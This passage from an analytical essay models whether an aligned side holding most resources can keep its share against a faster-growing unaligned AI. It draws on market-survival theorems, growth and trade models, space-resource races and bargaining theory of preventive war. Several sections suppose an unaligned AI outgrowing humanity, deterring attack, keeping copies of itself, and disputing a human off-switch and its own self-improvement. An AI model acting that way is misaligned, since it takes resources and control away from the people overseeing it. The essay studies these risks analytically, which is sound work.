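Pitsuwan's working paper for the Global Priorities Institute models a similar conflict between generations. Each generation can use a risky technology that benefits it but may do catastrophic harm to others, or a safe one with a known payoff. A generation that avoids catastrophe may still suffer in old age from the next generation's choices. Two rivals in a standoff at least live at the same time and can bargain over the danger, but the reckless side would want something in return for giving up a gamble that raises its expected share from 1% to 7%.

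Copying the gamble would make the aligned side worse off. Suppose it also grew by 10% a year, and its own methods added a separate 2% yearly chance of destroying everyone. It would keep its 99% share if the world survived, but the chance of survival would fall from about 13% to under 2%, and so would its expected share. In Wei Dai's terms, the narrow claim that the aligned side can match a rival's growth would hold for as long as the world survived, but the stronger claim that this leads to an acceptable outcome would fail.

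When risks are private, having many independent agents protects them from one another's failures, but it also makes a global catastrophe more likely. If ten agents each had a separate 2% yearly chance of destroying the world, the chance of catastrophe would reach 87% within ten years, compared with a hundred years for a single agent.

These results depend on the 2% figure, which is only an illustration. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the world would survive the century about 90% of the time, and the aligned side would lose more of its expected share to its rival's faster growth than to the risk of extinction. Christiano would then be right that accidental extinction is relatively unlikely, but people could still lose about half of the future to recklessness. Growing in a way that might provoke an attack is also a gamble that endangers both sides, although the odds would depend on how the other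 side responded.

### Which investors survive

Economists have studied whether bold or cautious investors keep their share of a market in the long run. *Survival investment strategies in a continuous-time market model with competition* (Zhitlukhin, 2019) defines a "survival" strategy as one that almost surely keeps an investor's share from approaching zero, whatever the other investors do. No competitor's wealth can grow faster in the long run than that of an investor who uses such a strategy.

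*Capital growth and survival strategies in a market with endogenous prices* (Zhitlukhin, 2021) shows how to construct a survival strategy when investors' choices affect prices. The investor imagines that everyone uses the same strategy, works out the resulting prices, and chooses the portfolio with the highest expected logarithm of wealth at those prices. This is a more general form of the Kelly rule. Anyone whose strategy stays sufficiently different from this one eventually loses nearly all of their share.

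In Zhitlukhin's model, the investor needs to know the total wealth in the market and the probabilities of different payoffs, but not what competitors are doing. This supports Christiano's version of strategy-stealing, in which an aligned AI searches for a good strategy of its own instead of spying on its rival. However, every investor in the model has the same investments available, so it doesn't cover investments that one side refuses on moral grounds.

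An investor can keep their share of a market and still lose their wealth. *Relative growth optimal strategies in an asset market game* (Drokin and Zhitlukhin, 2019) gives an example in which one investor follows the best strategy for relative wealth, but the others invest so badly that total wealth shrinks towards nothing, and the first investor's wealth shrinks with it. Someone who held cash would have kept their money. In a standoff, an aligned side determined to match its rival could make a similar mistake.

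*Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) finds that in a growing economy, the agent with the lowest effective risk aversion survives. That agent may survive more because it saves than because it gambles. In models of this type, the agents who mind risk least are also those for whom extra consumption loses its value most slowly, so they save more in a growing economy, like the AI in the earlier example of 20% growth.

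Muraviev calls the risk aversion "effective" because it also depends on habit. Agents compare what they consume with a standard of living that rises with the economy. Among agents whose ordinary risk aversion is above 1, the one with the strongest habit survives, because keeping up with the rising standard makes it more aggressive. Agents whose risk aversion is below 1 are already bold, and among them the one with the weakest habit survives. Muraviev explains that too much aggressiveness can cause bubbles that drive an agent out of the market. The model therefore gives some advantage to an AI that always wants more, but not to one that takes every gamble.

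Investors also have to know the odds. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two kinds of learner. One starts with a list of possible models of the market and updates their probabilities as results come in. The other adjusts its investments to do nearly as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The first learner drives the second out of the market if the correct model is on its list, but is itself driven out if every model on the list is even slightly wrong.

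A reckless AI that misjudged a danger could lose share in the same way, so careful testing might be worth the effort because it would improve the aligned side's estimates. But investors in these models can learn from many small losses, while no one could survive enough ruinous accidents to estimate how likely they are. An overconfident AI might hold a large share for decades before such an accident happened.

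Real markets may also be slow to remove bad strategies. In Bouchaud and Farmer (2020), *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, new agents with naive beliefs keep replacing old ones. Agents continue to disagree, those with accurate beliefs gain no advantage, and successful bold bets create large fortunes. In *Dreamtime Finance*, Robin Hanson predicts that funds that roughly follow the Kelly rule and reinvest most of their gains will eventually dominate finance unless the world coordinates to block them. He notes that a century of large financial markets has been nowhere near long enough for this to happen, and thinks the main barrier is that few funds are able and willing to reinvest most of what they earn.

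### Expected share and most likely share

The aligned side's expected share can differ greatly from its most likely share. The table shows both for the examples above, in which each gamble carries a 2% yearly chance of ruin. A destroyed world counts as a share of zero.

| Who takes the risk | Whom it can destroy | Most likely result after 100 years | Aligned side's expected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
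| One unaligned agent | Only itself | Aligned side owns everything | 93% |
| 1,000 independent unaligned agents | Only the agent that fails | Aligned side owns about 88% | 88% |
| One unaligned agent | Both sides | No one survives | 6% |
| Both sides | Both sides | No one survives | 2% |

Christiano hoped that people with 99% of resources would keep 99% on average across possible outcomes, so the strategy-stealing assumption should be judged by expected share. In the first row, the aligned side will probably gain share, but on average it loses six percentage points. Someone who looked only at the most likely result would conclude that recklessness harms only the reckless side. They would also miss the difference between the last two rows, where the aligned side loses most of its remaining expected share by copying the gamble.

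The survival theorems describe what happens with probability 1 in the long run. If a share almost surely shrinks to zero, its average must eventually shrink to zero too, because no share can exceed 100%. But the average can rise for a century first, as it does for the single reckless agent. If the contest ends during that century, perhaps because the two sides agree to divide the remaining territory, the agent avoids the ruin that would eventually have come.

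Christiano had argued for using expected shares in an earlier essay, *risk aversion and investment for altruists*. He wrote that an investor who wants influence should maximize the expected fraction of world wealth they control. An extra dollar is then worth more when the rest of the world is poor. This favours caution, because a careful investor still has money after a crash that ruins everyone else. Christiano also concluded that such an investor should act as if maximizing the expected logarithm of the world's wealth. Commenters questioned this step, and one found a mistake in their own attempt to derive it.

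Expected share measures what people care about only if value rises in proportion to resources. On the diminishing view described earlier, where 1% of resources achieves half of the possible value, a gamble that could ruin only the rival would lower the aligned side's expected value from 99% of the maximum to 98.9%. A gamble that could destroy both sides would lower it to 13%. On the linear view, it would fall from 99% to 93% with the first gamble and to 6% with the second. On either view, people should be willing to give up far more to prevent gambles that endanger everyone than those that endanger only the gambler.

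## Whether copying, trade and size let the slower side keep up

A faster-growing rival takes most of the total only if its advantage lasts. The aligned side might catch up by copying the rival's inventions, or share in its growth through trade. Being larger might even make the aligned side grow faster than a rival that spends nothing on alignment.

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson considers these possibilities for countries. He asks whether a country that leads in AI could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone or breaking international norms, and he sets aside the chance that others would use force to stop it. In his scenarios, every country can use AI safely, so they differ at first only in size or technology.

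### When a larger economy grows faster

Davidson expects advanced AI to make growth superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself rises as the economy gets larger. At present, an economy can't turn extra output into many more workers. Once AI and robots can do all the work, it can, and the new workers produce more output still. He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

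where Y0 is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. At any moment, the growth rate is k times the economy's current size, so an economy that is twice as large grows at twice the rate. Suppose two economies start at sizes 2 and 1 and grow at 6% and 3% a year. The larger one is 3.5 times the size of the smaller after ten years, and 11 times after fifteen. Before the end of the seventeenth year, the formula gives the larger economy an infinite size, so it can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth down.

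Davidson also explains the widening lead as a constant gap in time. If one country's economy is 50% larger than another's and both grow at about 3% a year, the larger is about 14 years ahead. If both then follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead. But once economies double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large.

The equation can also illustrate a contest between aligned and unaligned AI. Suppose alignment makes an economy grow 10% more slowly than an unaligned economy of the same size. If the two sides have sizes A and U, their growth rates are 0.9kA and kU. The aligned side gains share when 0.9A is greater than U, which means it has more than 1/1.9, or about 53%, of the total. With a 99% share, it would grow about 89 times as fast as its rival.

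If the aligned side's share is below 53%, the same feedback speeds up its loss of share. Starting with half of the total, it would have 8% by the time its rival had grown a hundredfold, compared with 39% if size made no difference to growth.

Growth might depend less on size than it does in Davidson's equation. The table shows how large the aligned side's share must be for that share to grow, given different effects of doubling an economy's size.

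| Cut in growth due to alignment, at equal size | Doubling size doubles the growth rate | Doubling size raises the growth rate by 41% | Doubling size raises the growth rate by 7% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 51% | 53% | 63% |
| 10% | 53% | 55% | 74% |
| 30% | 59% | 67% | 97% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% | 99.9% |

Even a small growth advantage from size would therefore give a lot of protection to an aligned side that starts with 99%. With a 10% cut, it would hold its share if doubling its size raised its growth rate by only 1.6%. This is a serious objection to the argument for share erosion, which is based on the assumption that the side with lower costs grows faster.

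The objection depends on a disputed forecast, though. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect advanced AI to speed up growth much. Wachter and Wachter describe estimates that start at a total productivity gain of about 0.7 percentage points over ten years and go far higher. Their own model gives expected long-term growth of about 7% a year. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the conditions for explosive growth from automated AI research as demanding. If growth were steady, even at 7% a year, the larger side would gain nothing from its size.

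Britain, too, got ahead in the Industrial Revolution without being a large economy. It had the new technology early, and by the figures Davidson uses, its share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to that period, when industrializing nations began to grow faster than the rest. Early use of AI follows wealth more than size. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), people in Singapore use AI 4.6 times as much as would be expected from the country's population.

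A small unaligned AI could outgrow a much larger rival in the same way if it alone had a better technology. Davidson considers a company that owns $1 trillion of machines and factories, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world, and has nine months before anyone matches its AI. If its machines could double every month, it would finish with $512 trillion. If they took a year to double, it would have only about $1.7 trillion. Davidson originally bet that doubling would not be so fast this soon after human-level AI arrives. He later found it more plausible, because the company could first use its AI to make much better AI. The 53% threshold assumes that the two sides have similar technology, so it doesn't apply here.

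### What trade does to an advantage of size

Countries that trade with one another share some of the benefits of size. The US produces about a quarter of world output, and Davidson points out that the other countries would outgrow it if they all traded freely with one another. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the US above half, and that the US and its allies together are already above it.

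Trade between aligned and unaligned AI would reduce the aligned side's advantage from being larger. Suppose they traded so freely that both sides' growth depended on their combined output. The aligned side would still grow 10% more slowly, but its size would no longer help it grow faster than its rival. If its share started at 99%, it would fall to about 92% by the time its rival had grown two-billion-fold, whereas without trade it would have risen.

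Trade can share some of this benefit without reversing the result. Suppose each side's growth depends on its own size plus a fraction m of the other's. If the aligned side is ahead by 99 to 1, its growth rate is proportional to 0.9 × (99 + m) and its rival's to 1 + 99m. These are equal when m is about 0.9, so the aligned side would keep gaining share unless trade gave its rival about 90% or more of the growth benefit of the larger economy. If the aligned side were ahead by only 2 to 1, the threshold would be about 73%.

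How the two sides divide the immediate profits also matters. If they have 99 units and 1 unit, and a deal creates 2 more, an equal split gives them 100 and 2. Both sides are richer, but the ratio between them falls from 99:1 to 50:1. Dividing the gain in proportion to size would leave the shares unchanged. Davidson considers this kind of split natural among countries, and notes that trade has not given the US a majority of world output in the past century.

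A side with more than half of output could refuse to trade and still outgrow its rival, so it could insist on deals that preserve its lead. But to do this it would have to act as one, and its companies have other incentives. A company that sells advanced robots to the rival side keeps the profit, while everyone on its own side is worse off when the rival learns how to build them. Davidson thinks a government would have to block many such sales, even though they make the country richer in the short run.

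Davidson next considers the objection that no country makes everything it needs. Chip production depends on specialized suppliers in many countries, and a country that stopped trading would have to recreate their work. He supposes that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country that had more than half of total output would still have more than half, and with economies doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also stop trading gradually, so that its output never fell.

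For aligned and unaligned AI, the damage might be less equal. An unaligned AI with 1% of resources is likely to depend more on imports than an aligned rival with 99%, in which case a break in trade would immediately increase the aligned side's share. But an unaligned AI in a standoff already has its own factories, and it might make something the other side can't replace, such as the best chips. If so, the aligned side could lose more from a break and would find it hard to set the terms of trade.

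The aligned side also has to stay together. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners could do the same to the other 25, so people who foresee this might never form the first bloc. He thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could hold a bloc together. This risk matters here because Christiano's argument divides humanity into 99 groups, each as large as the unaligned AI. If those groups did not share the benefits of size, each would grow 10% more slowly than the AI. To outgrow it, they would have to form blocs at least 11% larger than the AI.

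### How copying narrows a lead

Davidson thinks the best reason to doubt that one country could outgrow the world is technological diffusion, the spread of methods through copying. Followers can study what the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the US for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with the computing it used to answer.

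Trade makes copying harder to prevent. AI is most valuable when it works with factories, raw materials and people, and most of these are outside any one country. Davidson expects American AI systems to direct workers in places like Germany, where existing factories would build the first advanced robots and those robots would build the next generation. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it.

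A company can restrict copying on a smaller scale. Anthropic's researchers use its Fable model to automate much of their work on new AI, but Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that the company built safeguards into the model to stop outsiders from using it for frontier AI development.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that does its own research and also copies a fixed fraction of its remaining gap with the leader each month. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind, copies about 10.6% of the gap a month, and gets 81% of its initial progress from copying. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would still need 12 months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. Copying would stop once the follower caught up. These figures describe a scenario and are not measurements of any country.

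In a simplified version of Gan's model, copying can turn a growing gap into a fixed one. Suppose the leader advances at a steady pace and the follower's own research is 10% slower. Each month, the follower loses a tenth of a month's progress but closes 10.6% of the gap by copying. These effects balance when the follower is about 0.94 months behind, so the gap settles there. If each side's economy kept pace with its technology and doubled every year, this lag would make the follower's economy only about 5% smaller than the leader's.

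Copying may become much less effective once AI does the research. Engineers need months to take apart a product, work out how it was made and set up a factory to make their own. If the leader's research runs a hundred times faster than before, the product may be obsolete long before they finish. The leader's secrets would also be harder to steal if they were kept in a guarded data centre and no human employees knew them.

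But the follower would have AI too. There is no obvious reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since a copier has the same tools and can also study the finished product. The outcome depends on how good the follower's AI is when the leader pulls ahead. In the simplified version of Gan's model, if both sides' research became a hundred times faster but copying stayed as slow as before, the follower would still be about a month behind, which would amount to nearly eight years of progress at the old pace. If copying also became a hundred times faster, the lag would shrink to about seven hours.

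Copying also has to outweigh the ways in which a lead can feed itself. In Sytsma's model, better AI leads to wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. Suppose copying and other pressures would close a lead in technology at 14% a year, which halves it about every five years, and would close a lead in use at the same rate. Each lead also adds to the other. Let β be the yearly effect of use on technology and ρ the effect of technology on use. In the simplest case, where hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, both leads eventually disappear if

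β × ρ < 0.14²

and grow without limit if the product is larger. Sytsma concludes that a lead can become self-sustaining even if AI does not rapidly improve itself. Followers may be copying successfully all along and still fall further behind.

In Davidson's essay, copying helps the countries that would otherwise be left behind. But an unaligned AI that started with 1% of resources would probably do only a small part of the world's research, so it would have much more to learn from the aligned side than the aligned side would have to learn from it. Copying could then remove the protection that a large aligned side gets from its size. Copying would help people most if the unaligned side led in technology, or if the aligned side had already become a minority.

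### What copying cannot cancel

Copying can give the aligned side its rival's inventions, but not the time or money the rival saves by leaving out safeguards. In the earlier example, the unaligned side grows at 20% a year and the aligned side, with 10% lower productivity, grows at 17.5%. If the unaligned side invents a robot that doubles productivity, its growth rises to 45%. The gap widens to 27.5 percentage points if the unaligned side keeps the design to itself. If the aligned side copies the robot, its growth rises to 40%, but the gap is still five points, twice the 2.5 points before the invention.

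The aligned side could remove those five points only by finding safeguards that slow growth less or by giving some safeguards up. Aligned developers can copy better safeguards from one another. If they gave some up, the gains could go to an AI that was no longer aligned. Copying and trade don't make people save more of their income or drop scruples about how they treat others, so growth gaps caused by differences in saving or scruples could also last.

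Some inventions are harder to copy safely than others. Engineers can test a stolen battery design by building the battery. But a working copy of an AI system trained by the unaligned side might pursue that side's goals, and the aligned side has no sure way to check. It would have to study the methods behind the system and train its own version, which takes longer than running the copy. Copying is therefore likely to be slowest for AI, where a lead may matter most.

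### Unclaimed resources and the advantage of arriving first

Even a temporary lead could have permanent effects if the two sides divide up unclaimed resources while it lasts. The largest by far are in space. Davidson asks whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system, but leaves the question open. The answer depends on how claims to space resources work.

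If each side claims new resources in proportion to its size, the division locks in the shares they hold at the time. An aligned side that started with 99% and grew ten percentage points a year more slowly than its rival would get 93% in a division after 20 years, but only 64% after 40. If increasing returns were raising its share, it would get more from a later division.

A rule that gives everything to whoever arrives first can reward a tiny advantage in speed. Suppose aligned spacecraft travel at 99% of the speed of light and leave a year before unaligned ones that travel at 99.9%. The aligned craft arrive first at every star within about 110 light-years, and the unaligned craft arrive first at every star beyond that. Because the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, the unaligned craft would reach almost all of it first, despite being less than 1% faster.

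The smaller side might easily have enough energy for this. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would take minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. If it took one hour, a side that controlled 1% of that output could supply the energy in about four days. The essay also argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely. This applies whether the systems are first allocated by finders keepers or by auction, though an auction would favour the richer side over the faster one.

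But arriving slightly earlier may not be enough to hold a star. Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, suggests in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* that a new settlement would be vulnerable for about 20 years, until it had built a basic set of solar collectors around the star. In the spacecraft example, the unaligned side would arrive that far ahead only at stars more than about 2,300 light-years away, though that still includes most of the galaxy.

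Stone thinks the contest is more likely to be decided around the Sun. A side could mine asteroids, turn the material into solar collectors, and use their energy to mine more. This growth starts slowly. Stone cites a published plan to mine Mercury instead, in which the mining lasts 31 years and 99% of it happens in the last four. A small head start can therefore give the first side about five times as much energy as the second near the end. Stone also estimates that the first side's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years, so a rival that noticed only then would need $40 billion to match an original investment of $500 million. The leader could also shade its rival's collectors by building closer to the Sun.

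Davidson, commenting on Stone's essay, isn't sure that space adds much to the contest. He guesses that Earth has room for so much growth that increasing returns could decide the outcome before either side leaves the planet. If so, the size of each side's economy on Earth would matter more than who launched first.

Current law restricts only some of these claims. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty prohibits territorial claims on the Moon and other celestial bodies (EurAsian Times, 2026). But Stone says that US law allows companies to mine asteroids, and that building collectors around the Sun is legal. A first mover might also try to stop others from leaving Earth. *Could space debris block access to outer space* finds that filling orbits with debris would be a poor way to do this, because the first mover could launch only a limited amount before others intervened, and stronger shielding could protect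 later spacecraft. It leaves open whether better methods exist.

Deterrence might do little to secure a share of resources that nobody owns yet. In a comment on a related essay, Stone imagines two superpowers, only one of which can reach other stars. The other could demand half of the galaxy and threaten a war that would destroy both, but Stone doubts that anyone would believe the threat, since the people of the superpower making it would gain nothing by carrying it out.

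## Whether the standoff survives a shifting balance

A side that expects to lose most of its share may start a preventive war, attacking while it is still strong. If the gap in growth gave the aligned side enough reason to do this, it would end the peace that lets both sides grow. The argument's first two premises, that neither side can safely attack and that both can still grow, might then both be true only for a short time.

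### What war is worth to each side

Most disputes between states end without a war, because war destroys things that the two sides could have divided. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that under very broad conditions rational states can find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model to people and AI systems, where the AI systems have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's.

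In the model, two sides dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, war destroys a fraction d of the prize and the winner takes the rest. If the first side wins with probability p, war is worth p(1 − d) to it and (1 − p)(1 − d) to its rival. In Goldstein's example, each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the prize, so war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. Both sides would therefore rather accept any split that gives each of them more than 0.4 than fight.

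The range of acceptable splits moves when the balance changes. If the first side's chance of winning falls to 30%, war becomes worth 0.24 to it and 0.56 to its rival. An equal split then gives the rival less than it expects from fighting, so the first side has to give up at least another 0.06 of the prize to keep the peace. Strong deterrence can protect what a weaker side already holds. If war destroys 90% of the prize, it is worth only 0.07 to the stronger side, which then has no reason to fight over an equal split.

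Rational rivals may still go to war if they disagree about who would win. Each knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and each has a reason to bluff. They may also go to war if there is a bargain they both prefer to fighting but they cannot trust each other to keep it. A shifting balance creates this mistrust because the rising side will be able to demand better terms later.

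### When a declining side attacks first

Goldstein describes a contest with two rounds. If the sides fight in the first round, the winner gets the benefits of both rounds. If they make a bargain instead, they face the same choice again in the second round, when their chances of winning may have changed.

Suppose two sides divide a prize worth 1 in each of two rounds, war destroys 20% of the value, and the declining side's chance of winning a war falls from 90% in the first round to 30% in the second. Fighting in the first round is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to the declining side, because the winner takes what is left of both prizes. To avoid war, the rising side can offer at most the whole first prize. In the second round, it needs to offer only what the declining side would then expect from fighting, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.24 to the declining side, so it attacks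 in the first round.

The table compares this case with one in which the balance shifts less and one in which war is more destructive.

| Declining side's chance of winning, now and later | Fraction that war destroys | Value of war now | Value of the best peace | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90%, then 30% | 20% | 1.44 | 1.24 | War |
| 90%, then 70% | 20% | 1.44 | 1.56 | Peace |
| 90%, then 30% | 90% | 0.18 | 1.03 | Peace |

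In the first case, both sides lose by going to war. If the rising side gave up all of the first prize and half of the second, the declining side would get 1.5 and the rising side 0.5. The rising side expects only 0.16 from war, so it would gladly promise this split, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was stronger.

With these chances of winning, the declining side accepts peace if war destroys more than a third of the prizes. A stable deterrence standoff therefore removes the motive for preventive war, but the aligned side's share keeps shrinking unless it can threaten its rival's growth or get the rival to agree to a fixed ratio.

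How much value a war destroys depends on what the two sides care about, though. A war that wrecked 90% of all factories would be a catastrophe for the people living through it. But if the winner's economy then grew at 20% a year, it would recover in about 13 years, and the distant stars would be undamaged. A side that cared only about who ends up with the stars would count this as a small loss. To deter that side, a war would have to risk killing everyone or doing permanent damage.

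Suppose the aligned side has a 99% chance of winning a war now and expects to end up with 4% of all resources if it doesn't fight. On the linear view of value, it should attack unless the war has more than about a 96% chance of destroying the winner too. On the diminishing view described earlier, where 1% of resources achieves half of the possible value, a chance of about 18% is enough to deter it. People who care most about the distant future are therefore the hardest to deter from preventive war. An unaligned AI that plans to expand into space might be equally hard to deter with damage it could repair, but if it is growing faster than the aligned side, it usually gains by waiting.

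Goldstein notes that the rising side may still strike first if it expects its rival to attack. In a stable standoff, the rising side would also suffer retaliation, so it has a reason to reassure the declining side. But some concessions shift the balance further. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars, in attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Goldstein's AI examples are disputes over an AI's right to improve itself and over a switch that lets people turn it off. A compromise on either makes one side weaker in the next negotiation. An aligned side that gave up chips or energy to keep the peace would also speed up its rival's growth.

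### Gradual and sudden shifts

According to Goldstein, Fearon argued in a later paper that rational rivals may be able to manage a continuous shift in power by bargaining. The rising side can compensate its rival for a small loss of future bargaining power by making a concession today. If the shift is large and sudden, even offering everything it has today may not be enough.

If the contest has many rounds, a declining side attacks when it expects its chance of winning a war to fall too quickly. Suppose the two sides divide a new prize of 1 every year, and each values next year's prize at 95% of this year's, so the whole series is worth 20. If war destroys 20% of that and the declining side has a 90% chance of winning, war now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 20 = 14.4 to it. If it waits a year, it can get at most this year's whole prize and then fight next year. Waiting is worth at least 14.4 only if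 its chance of winning next year is still about 88% or more. The declining side therefore attacks if it expects its chance to fall by more than about two percentage points in the coming year.

Ordinary growth gaps would rarely change the balance this quickly. In this example, if each side's chance of winning equals its share of resources, a growth gap below about 13 percentage points a year never gives the declining side enough reason to attack. When war is more destructive, the balance can shift much faster without provoking an attack. If war destroys 90%, the declining side attacks only if its chance of winning falls from 90% to below 42% within a year, and if war destroys 95%, no fall is large enough to make it attack.

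A more patient declining side is more willing to attack, because it gives more weight to the years in which it will be weak. If it values next year's prize at 99% of this year's and expects its chance of winning to fall below about 81% within the year, it attacks despite 90% destruction. However, the example assumes that the rising side will later offer no more than it must. If war would ruin both sides, the rising side also has a lot to lose, so the declining side might reasonably expect better terms.

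Goldstein draws on the political scientist Jack Levy, who argued that leaders treat the speed of a shift as a sign of how far it will go. A fast shift also leaves less time to rearm, find allies or negotiate. Levy thought the motive for preventive war was much weaker when the rising side seemed unlikely to overtake its rival. A single new weapon can change the balance much faster than economic growth does. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons.

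Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI to shift power against people, and two of them suggest the shift could be sudden. Under scaling laws, AI models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing, which by itself suggests a fairly steady rise. But models sometimes gain particular abilities abruptly as they get larger, and AI systems that improve other AI systems could set off a loop in which each improvement speeds up the next.

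A sudden gain in ability need not bring an equally sudden gain in military power. An AI that designs a better weapon still has to build it, and manufacturing takes time. The danger is greater when the weapon is software, since an AI that suddenly became much better at breaking into computers could threaten its rival's communications the same day. Goldstein's reasons also apply to AI in general, including the aligned side's, so the balance would shift suddenly only if one side made a breakthrough that the other could not soon match.

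Even a false belief that a breakthrough was near could provoke an attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's work to states racing to build superintelligence, notes that satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it runs. Goldstein adds that tests of AI ability do not measure the chances of victory, and that people and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently. People and AI systems have also never fought a war against each other from which either could learn.

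Strong deterrence makes some of these mistakes harmless. Even if each side is certain that it would win, and so expects 1 − d from war, they can still find a bargain if d is more than one-half, because half of the prize in peace is worth more than everything war would leave. Underestimating d is more dangerous. A side that wrongly believed it could destroy its rival's weapons before they were launched might attack even though the standoff was working.

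### Whether a small arsenal can deter a growing rival

Suppose a side is sure that 20 of its nuclear warheads would survive any first strike. It can then destroy 20 cities whether its rival's economy is twice as large as its own or fifty times as large. If the rival finds that loss unacceptable, the arsenal deters war however unequal the two economies become, because deterrence depends on the absolute size of the surviving force.

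But a rival that had spread across the solar system might be willing to lose 20 cities. Goldstein observes that the stronger side loses less from conflict as the difference in power becomes extreme, and compares this with a person stepping on an anthill. He leaves such extreme cases out of his analysis because bargaining models are of little use for understanding them. Share erosion could eventually lead to such a case, even if each side could ruin the other at the start.

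A growing rival could also buy defences. Suppose that stopping a warhead costs ten times as much as building one, and that both sides spend the same fraction of their output on this contest. The smaller side's deterrent then works until its rival is about ten times as large. If the aligned side starts ahead by 99 to 1, its rival reaches that size after about 690 years with a growth gap of one percentage point, or 69 years with a gap of ten. The aligned side can delay this by doubling the fraction of its output that it spends on weapons. Doing so adds another 69 years in the slow case but only seven in the fast one, and leaves less to reinvest.

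The same arithmetic suggests the standoff might not hold at the start, when the aligned side has 99 times its rival's resources and could easily stop every warhead the unaligned AI built. To deter everyone else with 1% of resources, the unaligned AI would have to devote a far larger fraction of its output to weapons, or an attack would have to take about a hundred times as many resources to stop as to launch. If that ratio applied to both sides, the aligned side would keep its own deterrent until its share fell to about 1%, which would protect people for a long time as their share eroded.

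A war would probably not harm both sides equally, because a plague that threatened everyone on Earth would not damage a data centre. Goldstein notes that AI systems may have no civilians or cities for the other side to hold hostage. An AI could also keep copies of itself in many places and carry on after losing most of them. To deter it, people would have to threaten things it needs, such as chip factories and power stations. But some of its data centres might be in human cities, where retaliation would kill the people it was meant to protect.

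Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a recognizable border and could agree on limits to any war. This might also strengthen deterrence by giving people a target away from their own cities, but it would give the systems a secure base in which to grow.

New technology could eliminate a deterrent long before growth alone did. Nuclear submarines survive a first strike because they are hard to find, and an AI with much better sensors might find them all. It might also disable the computers and radios that commanders use to order retaliation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* lists removing a rival's ability to strike back as one way the first state to build superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage. The essay estimates that the only state with superintelligence would have a better than even chance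 of gaining such an advantage by some route, but it doesn't calculate this figure from evidence.

A declining side whose deterrent fails loses bargaining power as well as protection from attack. If it has a 5% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the prize, it expects to get only 4% by fighting, so its rival can demand up to 96% without provoking a war. An aligned side whose share had fallen peacefully from 99% to 9% over many decades might then lose more than half of the remainder in a single negotiation. If it foresaw this, it would have a reason to attack while its weapons still worked, but the attack would be ruinous as long as its rival's weapons also worked.

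The peace also has to survive accidents and misjudgements. A one-point growth gap takes 460 years to turn a 99-to-1 lead into parity. The chance of staying at peace that long is about 63% if the chance of war is 0.1% each year, but only about 1% if it is 1% each year. A ten-point gap takes 46 years, which raises those chances of peace to about 96% and 63%. Slow erosion is therefore less likely to reach parity than fast erosion, unless the two sides become very good at avoiding war.

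### Shares of output in the nuclear era

The nuclear powers have already lived through large changes in the size of their economies. *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (Maddison, 2003) estimated each country's share of world output, adjusted for price differences.

| Share of world output | 1950 | 1973 | 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 27.3% | 22.1% | 21.4% |
| Soviet Union (its former territory in 2001) | 9.6% | 9.4% | 3.6% |
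| China | 4.5% | 4.6% | 12.3% |

In 1990, the year before the Soviet Union broke up, the United States produced about 21% of world output and the Soviet Union about 7%. The ratio of American to Soviet output had fallen from 2.9 in 1950 to 2.3 in 1973, but by 1990 it was back to 2.9. The economist György Simon attributes the Soviet Union's failure in this competition mainly to lower efficiency.

The two countries did not fight each other directly over either change. Around 1950, when the Soviet nuclear arsenal was still tiny, some American officials argued for attacking before it grew, but President Truman rejected the idea. Deterrence alone may therefore not explain the peace, since the United States also held back when it had much less to fear. Their rivalry is also a weak test of whether peace can survive a lasting growth gap, because the ratio between the two economies ended almost exactly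 where it began.

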